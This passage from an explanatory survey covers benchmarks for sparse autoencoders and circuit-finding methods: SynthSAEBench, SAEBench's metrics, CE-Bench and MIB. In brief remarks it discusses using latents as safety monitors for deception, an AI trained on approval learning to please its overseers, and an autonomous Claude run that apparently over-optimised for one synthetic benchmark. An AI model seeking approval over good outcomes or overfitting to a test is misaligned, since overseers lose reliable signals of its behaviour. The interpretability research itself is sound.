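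The second score, F1, measures whether latents fire at the right times. It compares each latent with the feature closest to it in direction, and here two latents may share a feature. Both latents are closest to "dog". Suppose "dog" fires in 100 activations. Latent 1 fires in 80 of these and nowhere else, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. Latent 2 fires in 90 of them and in 30 others, so its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.82. The average F1 is 0.85, even though neither latent detects leashes. A high F1 doesn't rule out duplicates, and the benchmark separately reports what fraction of latents have distinct closest features (half, in this case).

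Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with L0 between 15 and 45. The Matryoshka SAE did best on both scores. It learns to reconstruct the activation from its first 128 latents alone, then from its first 512, and so on. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88, although its reconstructions were poor. Probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activations. The comparison slightly favors the probes, because the researchers tuned a threshold for each probe, while a latent counts as firing whenever it is above zero.

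Matching Pursuit SAEs had the opposite profile, with the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. They choose latents one at a time, taking the direction that fits the activation best, subtracting its contribution, and repeating with what is left. To find out why they scored poorly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same number of features. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As one would expect, the other designs reconstructed the activations less well as overlap increased, but Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better while its MCC and F1 fell.

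The likely explanation is that many combinations of directions in a crowded space add up to nearly the same activation, so a more flexible search can find one that fits well without using the true features. On a real language model, a researcher would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues also found SAEs with high explained variance but weak feature recovery when they ran four designs on SynthSAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses the benchmark's known features to check other SAE metrics.

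### Whether the results carry over

The builders of these tests mostly defend them by arguing that failure on an easy case should count against a method. Gupta and colleagues expect a method that can't find accurate circuits in their small networks to fail on the largest language models too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see little hope for an SAE that fails even when every feature is a direction by construction. The argument seems right as long as the artificial case is easier in every way that matters to the method.

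A method may sometimes fail one of these tests because of how the test was built, as with the tiny gradients in InterpBench and the small dictionary in SynthSAEBench. Chanin later trained a dictionary of 4,096 directions with the true feature strengths supplied, so that it only had to learn the directions, and its MCC was still only about 0.87. When a dictionary has too few directions to represent every feature, mixing features reduces the reconstruction error. The best SAE in the original tests had an MCC of 0.78, so it was closer to the practical limit than it looks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also admit that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how correlated they are, so parts of their test could be harder than interpreting a real model. A failure is good evidence against a method once researchers have traced the failure to something that real models share, as the experiment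 on Matching Pursuit at least begins to do.

A success is weaker evidence, because the test reflects its builder's assumptions. Open Philanthropy had this worry about InterpBench, where each step has its own component, so a method that can only accept or reject whole components can get a perfect score. As future improvements, Gupta and colleagues suggest assigning steps to parts of components and training each network to follow many circuits. SynthSAEBench has a similar limitation, because all its features are straight directions, which are what an SAE is designed to find, while some features in real language models seem to be circular. An SAE could get a perfect score on this test and still miss circular features.

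Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have some evidence that their results transfer to language models. Several patterns known from language models also appear in SynthSAEBench. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, and probes beat SAEs. But the designers knew about these patterns beforehand and deliberately included properties known to give SAEs trouble. Stronger evidence would be an SAE improvement that was developed on the artificial data and then also worked on a language model.

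Chanin describes trying this in *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, working mostly on its own, raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, about the same as the probes, and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. The results on language models were inconclusive. One of the main changes, an encoder that corrects its choice of latents over several steps, seemed to break on language models at the setting that had worked on the artificial data. At gentler settings, Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. Testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing.

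Chanin suspects that Claude partly over-optimised for this set of artificial features, and planned to build synthetic models with different properties. Testing on those models should reveal which improvements depend on one model's settings. It would reveal which improvements depend on features being straight directions only if some of the new models have features that are not.

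## SAEBench: scoring sparse autoencoders on real language models

Researchers have usually ranked SAEs for real language models by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because new SAE designs kept improving on this measure, but it was unclear whether the gains had any practical value.

### Reconstruction at a given sparsity

Researchers often measure reconstruction with a score called loss recovered. They run the language model on the same text three times, once unchanged, once with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, and once with the activation set to zero. In each run they record the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token.

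```
loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)
```

H_orig is the loss of the untouched model, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss with zeros. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is (2.7 − 12.5) / (2.5 − 12.5) = 0.98. A score of 1 means the reconstruction works as well as the original activation, and 0 means it works no better than zeros.

Zeroing the activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, so even a score of 0.98 doesn't mean a reconstruction is nearly perfect. A small rise in loss can still mean the model is much less capable, as in the GPT-4 experiment.

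An SAE with unlimited latents could have a loss recovered of 1 at an L0 of 1 and still explain nothing. Real SAEs can also become sparser in ways that make their latents harder to understand. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat good reconstruction at a given L0 as necessary but not sufficient, and SAEBench adds seven other metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, at a given L0 | How much of the model's predictive ability survives | Web text |
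| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a latent predicts when it fires | Mixed text, much of it from the web |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents match a known concept | Biographies, product reviews, news, code, parliamentary speeches |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a general concept has gaps | First letters of words |
| RAVEL | Whether changing one fact leaves related facts alone | Cities and Nobel laureates |
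| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge | Dangerous biology |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting latents removes a classifier's bias | Biographies, product reviews |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's latents spares other concepts | Biographies, product reviews |

The whole suite takes about 110 minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of setup. That is fast enough for researchers to run it on every SAE they train, but keeping it fast limits the metrics to things a script can check quickly.

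### Describing latents and detecting concepts

Automated interpretability uses a language model, instead of a person, to read the passages that activate a latent. SAEBench samples 1,000 latents and, for each one, shows GPT-4o-mini passages that activate it, with the relevant tokens marked. GPT-4o-mini writes a description of the latent, then uses it to predict which of 14 unmarked passages activate the latent. These consist of two passages that activate the latent most strongly, two others that activate it, and ten random ones. The score is the accuracy of the predictions.

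If none of the random passages activate the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would be right ten times out of fourteen, or 71% of the time, so only the narrow range above that is useful. Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on two versions of Pythia-1B, one fully trained and one with random weights. The SAEs for the random network scored only slightly lower, although that network had learned nothing. Some of their latents probably respond to particular words, which makes those latents easy to describe.

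Readable latents would help someone search a model for behaviour nobody anticipated. But this metric is an average over a random sample of latents, so a good score doesn't show that the few latents involved in such behaviour are readable, or that the SAE has any latents for it.

Sparse probing starts from a concept the researchers have chosen. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, they average each latent's activity over the tokens of each passage. They pick the latent whose average differs most between positive and negative examples, train a simple classifier on that latent alone, and measure its accuracy on 1,000 new passages. They repeat this with the top two and top five latents.

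All the SAEs beat the same procedure applied to single entries of the residual stream, which got 65% right on Gemma-2-2B. But their scores were noisy and differed little from each other. After publication, the suite gained a version with 113 datasets, which Chanin later found to be the most reliable of the metrics he audited.

Sparse probing is fairly close to a practical use, since a safety monitor would also need a signal that fires when a chosen concept is present. However, the concepts it tests are unlike those a safety monitor would look for, and an SAE with a good latent for nurses may or may not have one for lying. Anyone who has the labels to find the right latent can also train an ordinary probe on the whole activation, which was 94% accurate on the trained Pythia-1B.

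### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined an SAE that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma-2-2B. One of the SAE's latents fires on most words that start with S, detecting them with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Another latent, which responds to the word "short" in its various forms, fires instead.

The "short" latent's direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component is only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. When the researchers disabled the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Disabling it had little effect if they removed the "starts with S" component beforehand, so the latent had absorbed the more general feature.

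SAEs do this because it makes them sparser. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are features with directions of length one at right angles to each other, and both have a strength of 1 when the model reads "short". An SAE with a clean latent for each must activate both, for a total activation of 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the model's activation alone with a value of √2, or about 1.41, while the "starts with S" latent stays inactive. Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption gives a lower L0 and a lower penalty.

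Absorption can make an SAE sparser whenever one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They also described a related problem, feature splitting, in which a concept divides into several latents, such as one for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a small l. Splitting is less harmful because the latents are easy to recognise and together still cover the concept.

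Their original metric disabled latents to check what they did, which only works in early and middle layers, before the model has moved the spelling information to another token. SAEBench uses a method that works at any layer:

1. Train a probe for each first letter, and treat its direction as the true feature.
2. Use sparse probing to find the main latent for that letter. Add further latents if each raises F1 by more than 0.03, so that ordinary splitting doesn't count as absorption.
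3. Take the words that the probe classifies correctly, and find those where the main latents supply less of the probe's direction than the activation contains.
4. For these words, calculate what share of the SAE's total contribution along that direction comes from other latents.

If the main latents contribute 1 unit and other latents contribute 3, absorption for that word is 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75. SAEBench averages this over all the words from step 3 that the probe got right, counting words with no shortfall as zero, and reports one minus that average, so higher scores are better. With the paper's settings, any non-main latent that contributes positively counts as absorbing, however little it contributes. Some of the measured absorption could therefore be accidental overlap between directions.

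Finding words that start with S doesn't require an SAE, but the test uses spelling because the right answer is certain. The failure it measures would matter a great deal in a safety monitor. Chanin and colleagues give bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where a user needs a latent to fire every time. If a latent for deception failed to fire on some cases, as the S latent does on "short", someone reading the passages that activate it most would not notice the failure.

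### Changing facts and removing knowledge

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an interpretability method can find the part of an activation that holds one fact about something but not other facts about it. SAEBench applies this test to cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender).

To change the country of Paris, the researchers run the SAE on the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo". They train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, decode the edited latents, and put the result back into the model. The Cause score is how often the intended fact changes, for example when the model outputs Japan as the country of Paris. The Isolation score is how often the other facts stay the same, for example when the model still outputs French as the language of Paris. The final score is the average of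 the two.

A set of SAEs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.698 on Cause and 0.736 on Isolation, averaging 0.717. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 on their own activations with a supervised method that learned its own directions as well as a mask. A perfect score may be impossible because country and continent are hard to separate, since a city in Japan is also in Asia. Huang and colleagues accept that a model may not store two such facts separately.

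RAVEL is relevant to safety because steering often aims to change one belief or tendency without side effects. But the researchers train the mask on 7,000 examples with known answers, which are easy to get for capital cities but much harder to get for a model's hidden goals.

Only the unlearning metric involves dangerous knowledge. It follows *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, in which Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models fail questions from WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test about hazardous biology. They first found latents that fired often on hazardous biology texts, leaving out any that fired on more than a small fraction of Wikipedia text. They then took the top 10 or 20 and forced each one to a large negative value whenever it fired.

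SAEBench then checks how many WMDP-bio questions the model still gets right, and whether it has got worse at unrelated subjects such as geography and US history. To filter out lucky guesses, it uses only questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This removes most of the test. One model that Farrell and colleagues tested answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly, but only 172 in every order. SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, discards those that push accuracy on the unrelated subjects below 99%, and reports the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the rest.

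Farrell and colleagues' experiments give reasons to doubt that this removes knowledge. In one case, they used a latent for natural selection and adaptation to change the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero left the probability of the right answer above 99%, but setting it to about −20 raised the probability of a wrong answer to the same level. On one of their two models, pushing the activation in random directions whenever the chosen latents fired worked as well as using the latents' own directions. The latents in that model seem to have detected biology questions, and the push simply disrupted the answers.

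The knowledge also stays in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can recover it by switching the SAE off. The method could still be useful to a company that only offers its model through a server. But Farrell and colleagues found that its side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing fine-tuning method, and concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve before the method could compete with fine-tuning.

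Other unlearning test sets exist, but Gemma-2-2B performed well enough for meaningful results only on the biology questions. The part of SAEBench closest to a safety use therefore depends on one set of questions and a model that answers few of them correctly.

### Removing a bias from a classifier

SCR comes from SHIFT, a method Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly in this data, and the classifier learned to rely on it. On a balanced set with men and women in both jobs, it got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

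The researchers then found the 67 SAE latents that mattered most to the classifier and read the passages that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to predicting profession, such as those that promote words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. They did this without using any examples of male nurses or female professors.

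This was meant as a small model of a safety problem. If people train an AI system on their own approval, "do what is good" and "do what the overseer approves of" may fit the training data equally well. People may be unable to supply examples that distinguish the two, especially if the system does things its overseers can't check. Even without such examples, someone who could read the system's reasons might be able to remove the bad ones.

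A benchmark can't employ a person to read latents for hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, first gave the job to a language model, and then tried leaving it out. In the version without a judge, they train a probe for the unwanted signal, gender, and rank the latents by how much they contribute to it:

```
contribution = (latent's direction · probe's direction) × (mean activity on one gender − mean activity on the other)
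```

They set the top latents to zero and measure how much of the possible improvement this achieves:

```
SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)
```

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on profession, A_abl is its accuracy after the deletion, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The oracle classifier got 93.0% in the SHIFT experiment, so SHIFT would have scored (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. SAEBench repeats the test with four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories, where the unwanted signal is whether a review is favourable. The main results use the top 20 latents.

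Scores with and without the language model judge correlated at 0.81, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the judge out of a quick test. But SHIFT was designed for cases where nobody has labels for the unwanted signal or knows in advance what it is, and SCR uses gender labels to find the latents. SCR therefore measures whether an SAE keeps gender separate from profession, but not whether a person reading the latents would have noticed that the classifier was using gender, which is the step that matters most for safety. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the original biographies task for this, comparing a new method with SHIFT and again having people pick out the gender latents.

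TPP extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. The researchers take five professions or five product categories and train a probe for each. They then delete the latents that contribute most to one class and measure the effect on every probe. Written as a drop in accuracy, as in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), the score is:

```
TPP = mean drop for the targeted class − mean drop for the other classes
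```

If deleting the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' by 2, the score for that class is 0.23. A high score means the SAE stores similar concepts in separate groups of latents. Someone who wanted to remove one capability and keep related ones would need this separation, though dentists and accountants are presumably easier to separate than vaccine design and weapon design.

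Both metrics usually add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the deletion, so that only the chosen latents change. However, this lets the probe still use information that the SAE failed to capture. In the Pythia-1B comparison, SAEs for the random network got higher TPP scores than SAEs for the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because probes on the random network were less accurate to begin with. Chanin later concluded in an audit that neither SCR nor TPP is reliable enough to use.

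### What the scores showed

The 2025 study scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues trained each one on a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to roughly 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain the results.

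Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, stood out. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed them to prevent absorption. In their main experiment, the dictionary has 65,536 latents and training uses five nested reconstructions. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

```
loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,   m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720, 65,536
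```

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short", the full reconstruction could still be perfect, but the smallest reconstruction would lack the S direction and have a larger error. Training therefore favors keeping the general latent active on "short" and using later latents for what is specific to that word.

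At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance in the activations and BatchTopK SAEs explained 72%, so a comparison based only on reconstruction would have favored BatchTopK. But the Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and needed one latent per first letter instead of three. They took about 50% longer to train.

In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), especially at an L0 of 40 to 200. For reconstruction at an L0 below 100, the order from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Rankings of the other designs also varied by metric. P-anneal had less absorption than Gated but worse reconstruction, and wide ReLU SAEs, the worst at reconstruction, had the best single-latent probing scores when their L0 was above 200.

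These results are good evidence that reconstruction predicts the other metrics poorly. They are weaker evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better in general, because the design and the benchmark share authors, and Bussmann and colleagues chose between two versions of the design partly by comparing evaluation scores. However, Matryoshka SAEs also recovered the most features on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known.

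The conflict between metrics became clearer as the SAEs' dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR got worse for most. A larger dictionary has more room for narrow latents like "short", each of which may take over some cases from a general one. In Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, reconstruction and interpretability also improved with size, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

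Karvonen and colleagues considered whether the SCR result arose simply because deleting 20 latents removes a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. They varied the number deleted from 5 to 500, and most designs still got worse with size. ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs were exceptions, though the ReLU SAEs had the lowest scores. They also held the amount of training data fixed, so the larger SAEs may have needed more.

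No value of L0 suited every metric. Lower values often gave latents that were easier to describe, while higher values improved reconstruction and RAVEL scores and reduced absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores sometimes peaked in between, and TPP scores were unexpectedly highest above 400, far outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise and advise researchers to compare designs at several values. Otherwise, a new design can appear better on a metric just because its L0 suits that metric.

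The results also depended on the language model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and gender too weakly for the test to work. If so, larger models should give clearer results, but the largest model they tested was Gemma-2-9B, and they used it only for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues concede that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks. They kept those tasks to cover more aspects of SAE quality, which makes sense if the purpose is to choose between SAEs. But the best SAE on a metric may still be a worse choice than a simpler method, so later studies compared SAEs with simpler methods directly.

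SAEBench also does not combine the metrics into one score, because they have different scales and noise levels and any weights would be arbitrary. A user who wants to edit facts and one who wants to read latents may reasonably choose different SAEs. The drawback is that, with eight metrics and many values of L0, the inventor of a new design has a good chance of finding a metric and an L0 at which it scores best.

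### How other researchers used the suite

Chanin calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs, and several later papers use it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites its results as a reason to build on the Matryoshka design, but notes that such SAEs may still learn different features between training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* compares its SAEs on RAVEL and the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, each over five training runs. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* uses sparse probing, SCR and TPP to study how a model's internals change during training. Karvonen and colleagues had warned that comparing scores across different models can be misleading, particularly for SCR and TPP, because the probes may start from different accuracies.

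In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) tried to replace the language model judge used in automated interpretability, because the judge's answers can vary between runs and may be biased. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. One pair contrasts an immensely powerful computer with a device that can't add two numbers. For each pair, they found the largest difference in any latent's average activity between the two stories, and the largest departure of any latent from its average over all the stories. They added the two results and subtracted a penalty for a high L0.

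To validate this score, Gulko and colleagues treated SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 SAEs as the ground truth. The two benchmarks ranked 77% of SAE pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance, and their rank correlation was 0.71. The correlation was 0.55 without the penalty, whose size they chose to maximise agreement with SAEBench's scores. They recommend the test as a first filter, and it could be useful for that because it needs few resources and gives the same result every time. But SAEBench's score is itself a proxy based on a language model's judgement, so agreement with it does not show that either benchmark measures understanding.

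CE-Bench also inherits the tendency to score larger dictionaries higher. Its scores rose steadily as JumpReLU SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, which Gulko and colleagues took as a sign that wider SAEs separate concepts better. But on SAEBench's absorption metric, JumpReLU SAEs got worse over the same range. Gulko and colleagues left Matryoshka SAEs out of their comparison of designs because they had no ground-truth interpretability scores from SAEBench for that design.

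## MIB: testing whether a method finds what drives the model's answer

SAEBench can only score SAEs and similar dictionaries. Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to test the causal claims of a wider range of methods. In one track, researchers submit a circuit that they think produces a behaviour. In the other, they submit a location in the activations where they think the model stores a causal variable. Both tracks swap activations inside the model and base the score on what it then outputs.

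### Tasks and matched prompts

Both tracks use four tasks, and the causal variable track adds RAVEL's questions about cities. The examples here are invented.

| Task | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed a pen to | Anna |
| Arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits | 17 + 25 = | 42 |
| Multiple choice about colours | A cup is green. What colour is it? (four options) | The letter for green |
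| ARC, in an Easy and a Challenge set | A school science question with four options | A letter |

MIB uses four models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues focus on combinations of task and model where the model gets at least 75% of the questions right, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability the model lacks. This leaves 11 combinations for circuits.

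Every prompt comes with counterfactual inputs, altered versions with a different answer. For the pen example, a counterfactual could have Anna hand the pen over, making the answer Tom. The choice of counterfactual affects what researchers can learn from a swap. If only the names change places, the swap isolates how the model picks a name, but if the whole sentence changes, the swap disturbs much more. Mueller and colleagues therefore fixed the pairs in advance, so that every circuit is tested on the same swaps.

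Researchers can download the training data and one test set. A second test set is private, and they have to upload their circuits or features to a public leaderboard to get a score on it. For the names task, the private set uses names and objects that do not appear in the training data or the public test set, so a circuit that only works for familiar names would score lower on it.

### Scoring a circuit

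To test a circuit, MIB runs the model on the original prompt but gives every component outside the circuit the activation it would have on the counterfactual. It then measures how strongly the model still prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one. The measure, m, is the difference between the two answers' logits, which are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. Faithfulness rescales it:

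```
faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))
```

Here m(model) is the preference of the untouched model, and m(nothing) is the preference when every component takes its counterfactual value. Suppose the preference for "Anna" over "Tom" is 5 in the untouched model, -3 when every component is swapped, and 3.4 when only the circuit is left intact. The faithfulness is (3.4 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.8.

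Faithfulness is usually easier to achieve with a larger circuit, so MIB scores circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. A whole component counts as all its outgoing connections, and a single entry of its output counts as the matching fraction of them. MIB summarises the curve of faithfulness against size in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and the best possible score is 0.

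In this invented example with fewer sizes, two methods produce these curves:

| Share of connections kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Each term below is the width of one interval times the average height over it:

```
CPR of A = 0.1×0.4 + 0.1×0.9 + 0.3×1.0 + 0.5×1.0 = 0.93
CPR of B = 0.1×0.5 + 0.1×1.2 + 0.3×1.4 + 0.5×1.2 = 1.19

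CMD of A = 0.1×0.6 + 0.1×0.1 + 0.3×0   + 0.5×0   = 0.07
CMD of B = 0.1×0.5 + 0.1×0.2 + 0.3×0.4 + 0.5×0.2 = 0.29
```

Method B has the better CPR and Method A has the better CMD. Faithfulness often exceeds 1 in practice because some components push the model away from the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. On the names task with Gemma-2, Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 3.20 for one method, which means its circuits had an average faithfulness above 3. The same method had a CMD of 0.04 there. The two scores must come from different circuits, since a curve with an average height of 3.2 can't stay close to 1. A researcher can rank connections by how much they help, which gives a high CPR, or by the size of their effect in either direction, which also keeps the ones that hurt.

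Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find circuits that do the task well, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one. CMD seems the better choice for safety. If a component suppressed an answer that the model would otherwise give, an auditor would want to know about it, but methods score higher on CPR when they leave it out.

Both areas measure circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits with up to 10% of the connections cover only a tenth of the range. These small circuits are the ones people are most likely to understand, but they have little influence on the score. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness up to 10% and perfect faithfulness from 20% onwards would still have a CMD of about 0.15, which is much better than the 0.7 or so that random circuits get.

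MIB also applies only one of the two usual disabling tests. It checks that the model can do the task when the rest of the network is disabled, but not that the model fails when the circuit is disabled. If the model has a backup mechanism for the task, a circuit can omit it and still get a perfect score. MIB also doesn't test explanations of what a circuit's parts do, which is why Khan and colleagues built their benchmark for AI agents.

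### Estimating which connections matter

The direct way to find a circuit is to patch one connection at a time and watch the output, but a language model has too many connections for this to be practical. Attribution patching, the gradient method that did poorly in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, estimates all the effects at once. It runs the model on both prompts and multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, which is the slope of m at the original activation:

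```
estimated effect = (original activation − counterfactual activation) × slope
```

The estimate is exact if the slope is constant between the two activations. Suppose m rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, patching it would lower m by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is 3 × 0 = 0, and the method would discard a connection that matters.

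Integrated gradients, a variant that several earlier circuit finders use, averages the slope at several points between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the distance and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. One version moves the input from the counterfactual prompt to the original in steps, and another moves the internal activations. Both need several gradient calculations instead of one.

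The version that moves the input did best overall. It beat plain attribution patching on CPR in all 11 combinations of task and model. In seven of them, including one tie, it had the highest CPR of all the original MIB methods that Arad and colleagues list. It also beat direct patching of single connections on both Qwen-2.5 tasks where direct patching was feasible, scoring 1.63 to 1.21 on the names task. This is possible because connections interact, so patching them one at a time measures each effect accurately but doesn't show which set of connections will work well together.

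The other scores are less decisive. On Llama's sums, the three main gradient methods all have a CMD of 0.01 or less, so the task can't show which is best. On ARC Challenge, the hardest set, plain attribution patching has a CMD of 0.18 and the integrated-gradients version 0.22. On MIB's one InterpBench network, the overall winner recovered the known circuit slightly less well than plain attribution patching did.

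A method's score also depends heavily on what it replaces activations with. On GPT-2 and the names task, plain attribution patching gets a CMD of 0.03 when it estimates the effect of inserting counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it uses average ones. MIB's test inserts counterfactual activations, so methods that estimate the effect of the same replacement have an advantage. Using a fixed procedure makes scores comparable, as Open Philanthropy hoped, but the scores partly reflect how closely a method matches that procedure.

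More recently, Arora and colleagues ran a method called RelP on MIB's circuit track. RelP freezes the model's nonlinear steps at their values on a given input, so the gradient passes through a simpler, linear version of the model and one calculation is enough. On Llama-3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on two. MIB served its purpose here by letting researchers compare a new method with established ones without a new argument about how to do so.

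### Swapping a causal variable

In the other track, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about the steps the model uses to compute its answer. For two-digit addition, a natural hypothesis is that the model adds the ones digits, determines whether to carry a 1, and uses the carry to get the tens digit.

An interchange intervention tests this. In 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42, while 30 + 47 has no carry. Someone who did the first sum on paper with the carry from the second would get 32, with 2 in the ones place and 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 in the tens place. The researcher makes the same change inside the network by running it on 17 + 25 but replacing whatever supposedly holds the carry with its value from 30 + 47. If the network outputs 32, the test counts as a success. The score is the percentage of such pairs on which the network does what the hypothesis predicts. MIB calls this faithfulness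 too, although the calculation differs from the one for circuits.

Copying the whole activation from one sum to the other would usually copy too much, since the activation may also hold the digits. Researchers therefore submit a featurizer, a function that rewrites the activation as a different list of numbers. They also submit a function that reverses it and specify which numbers hold the variable.

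Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation's axes. For example, suppose an activation has two entries, with the carry along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an unrelated property along (−0.8, 0.6). The original prompt has a carry of 1 and an unrelated value of 2, which gives the activation (−1, 2). The counterfactual has a carry of 0 and an unrelated value of 5, which gives (−4, 3). Changing only the original's carry to 0 should give (−1.6, 1.2). Swapping entries between the two activations can't produce this, because each entry mixes the two properties. DAS can rotate the axes until one matches the carry, then swap only the value along that axis. It finds the rotation by training on many pairs of prompts to make each swap produce the output expected under the hypothesis.

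The simpler methods learn a mask that selects which numbers to exchange from an existing list, either the raw entries of the activation or the latents of an SAE. Training a mask also uses the hypothesised variable, but a mask can't create new directions. For the answer variable on ARC Easy with Gemma-2, DAS scored 88, the mask over raw entries 82 and the mask over SAE latents 70. Other results for Gemma-2, averaged over layers and sets of counterfactuals, are below.

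| Variable | DAS | Mask over raw entries | Mask over SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a colour question | 95 | 84 | 73 | 61 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Carry in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not provide better features than the raw entries. This is a poor result for SAEs, which are meant to separate properties that the raw entries mix together. On the country variable, the SAE mask did no better than copying the whole activation.

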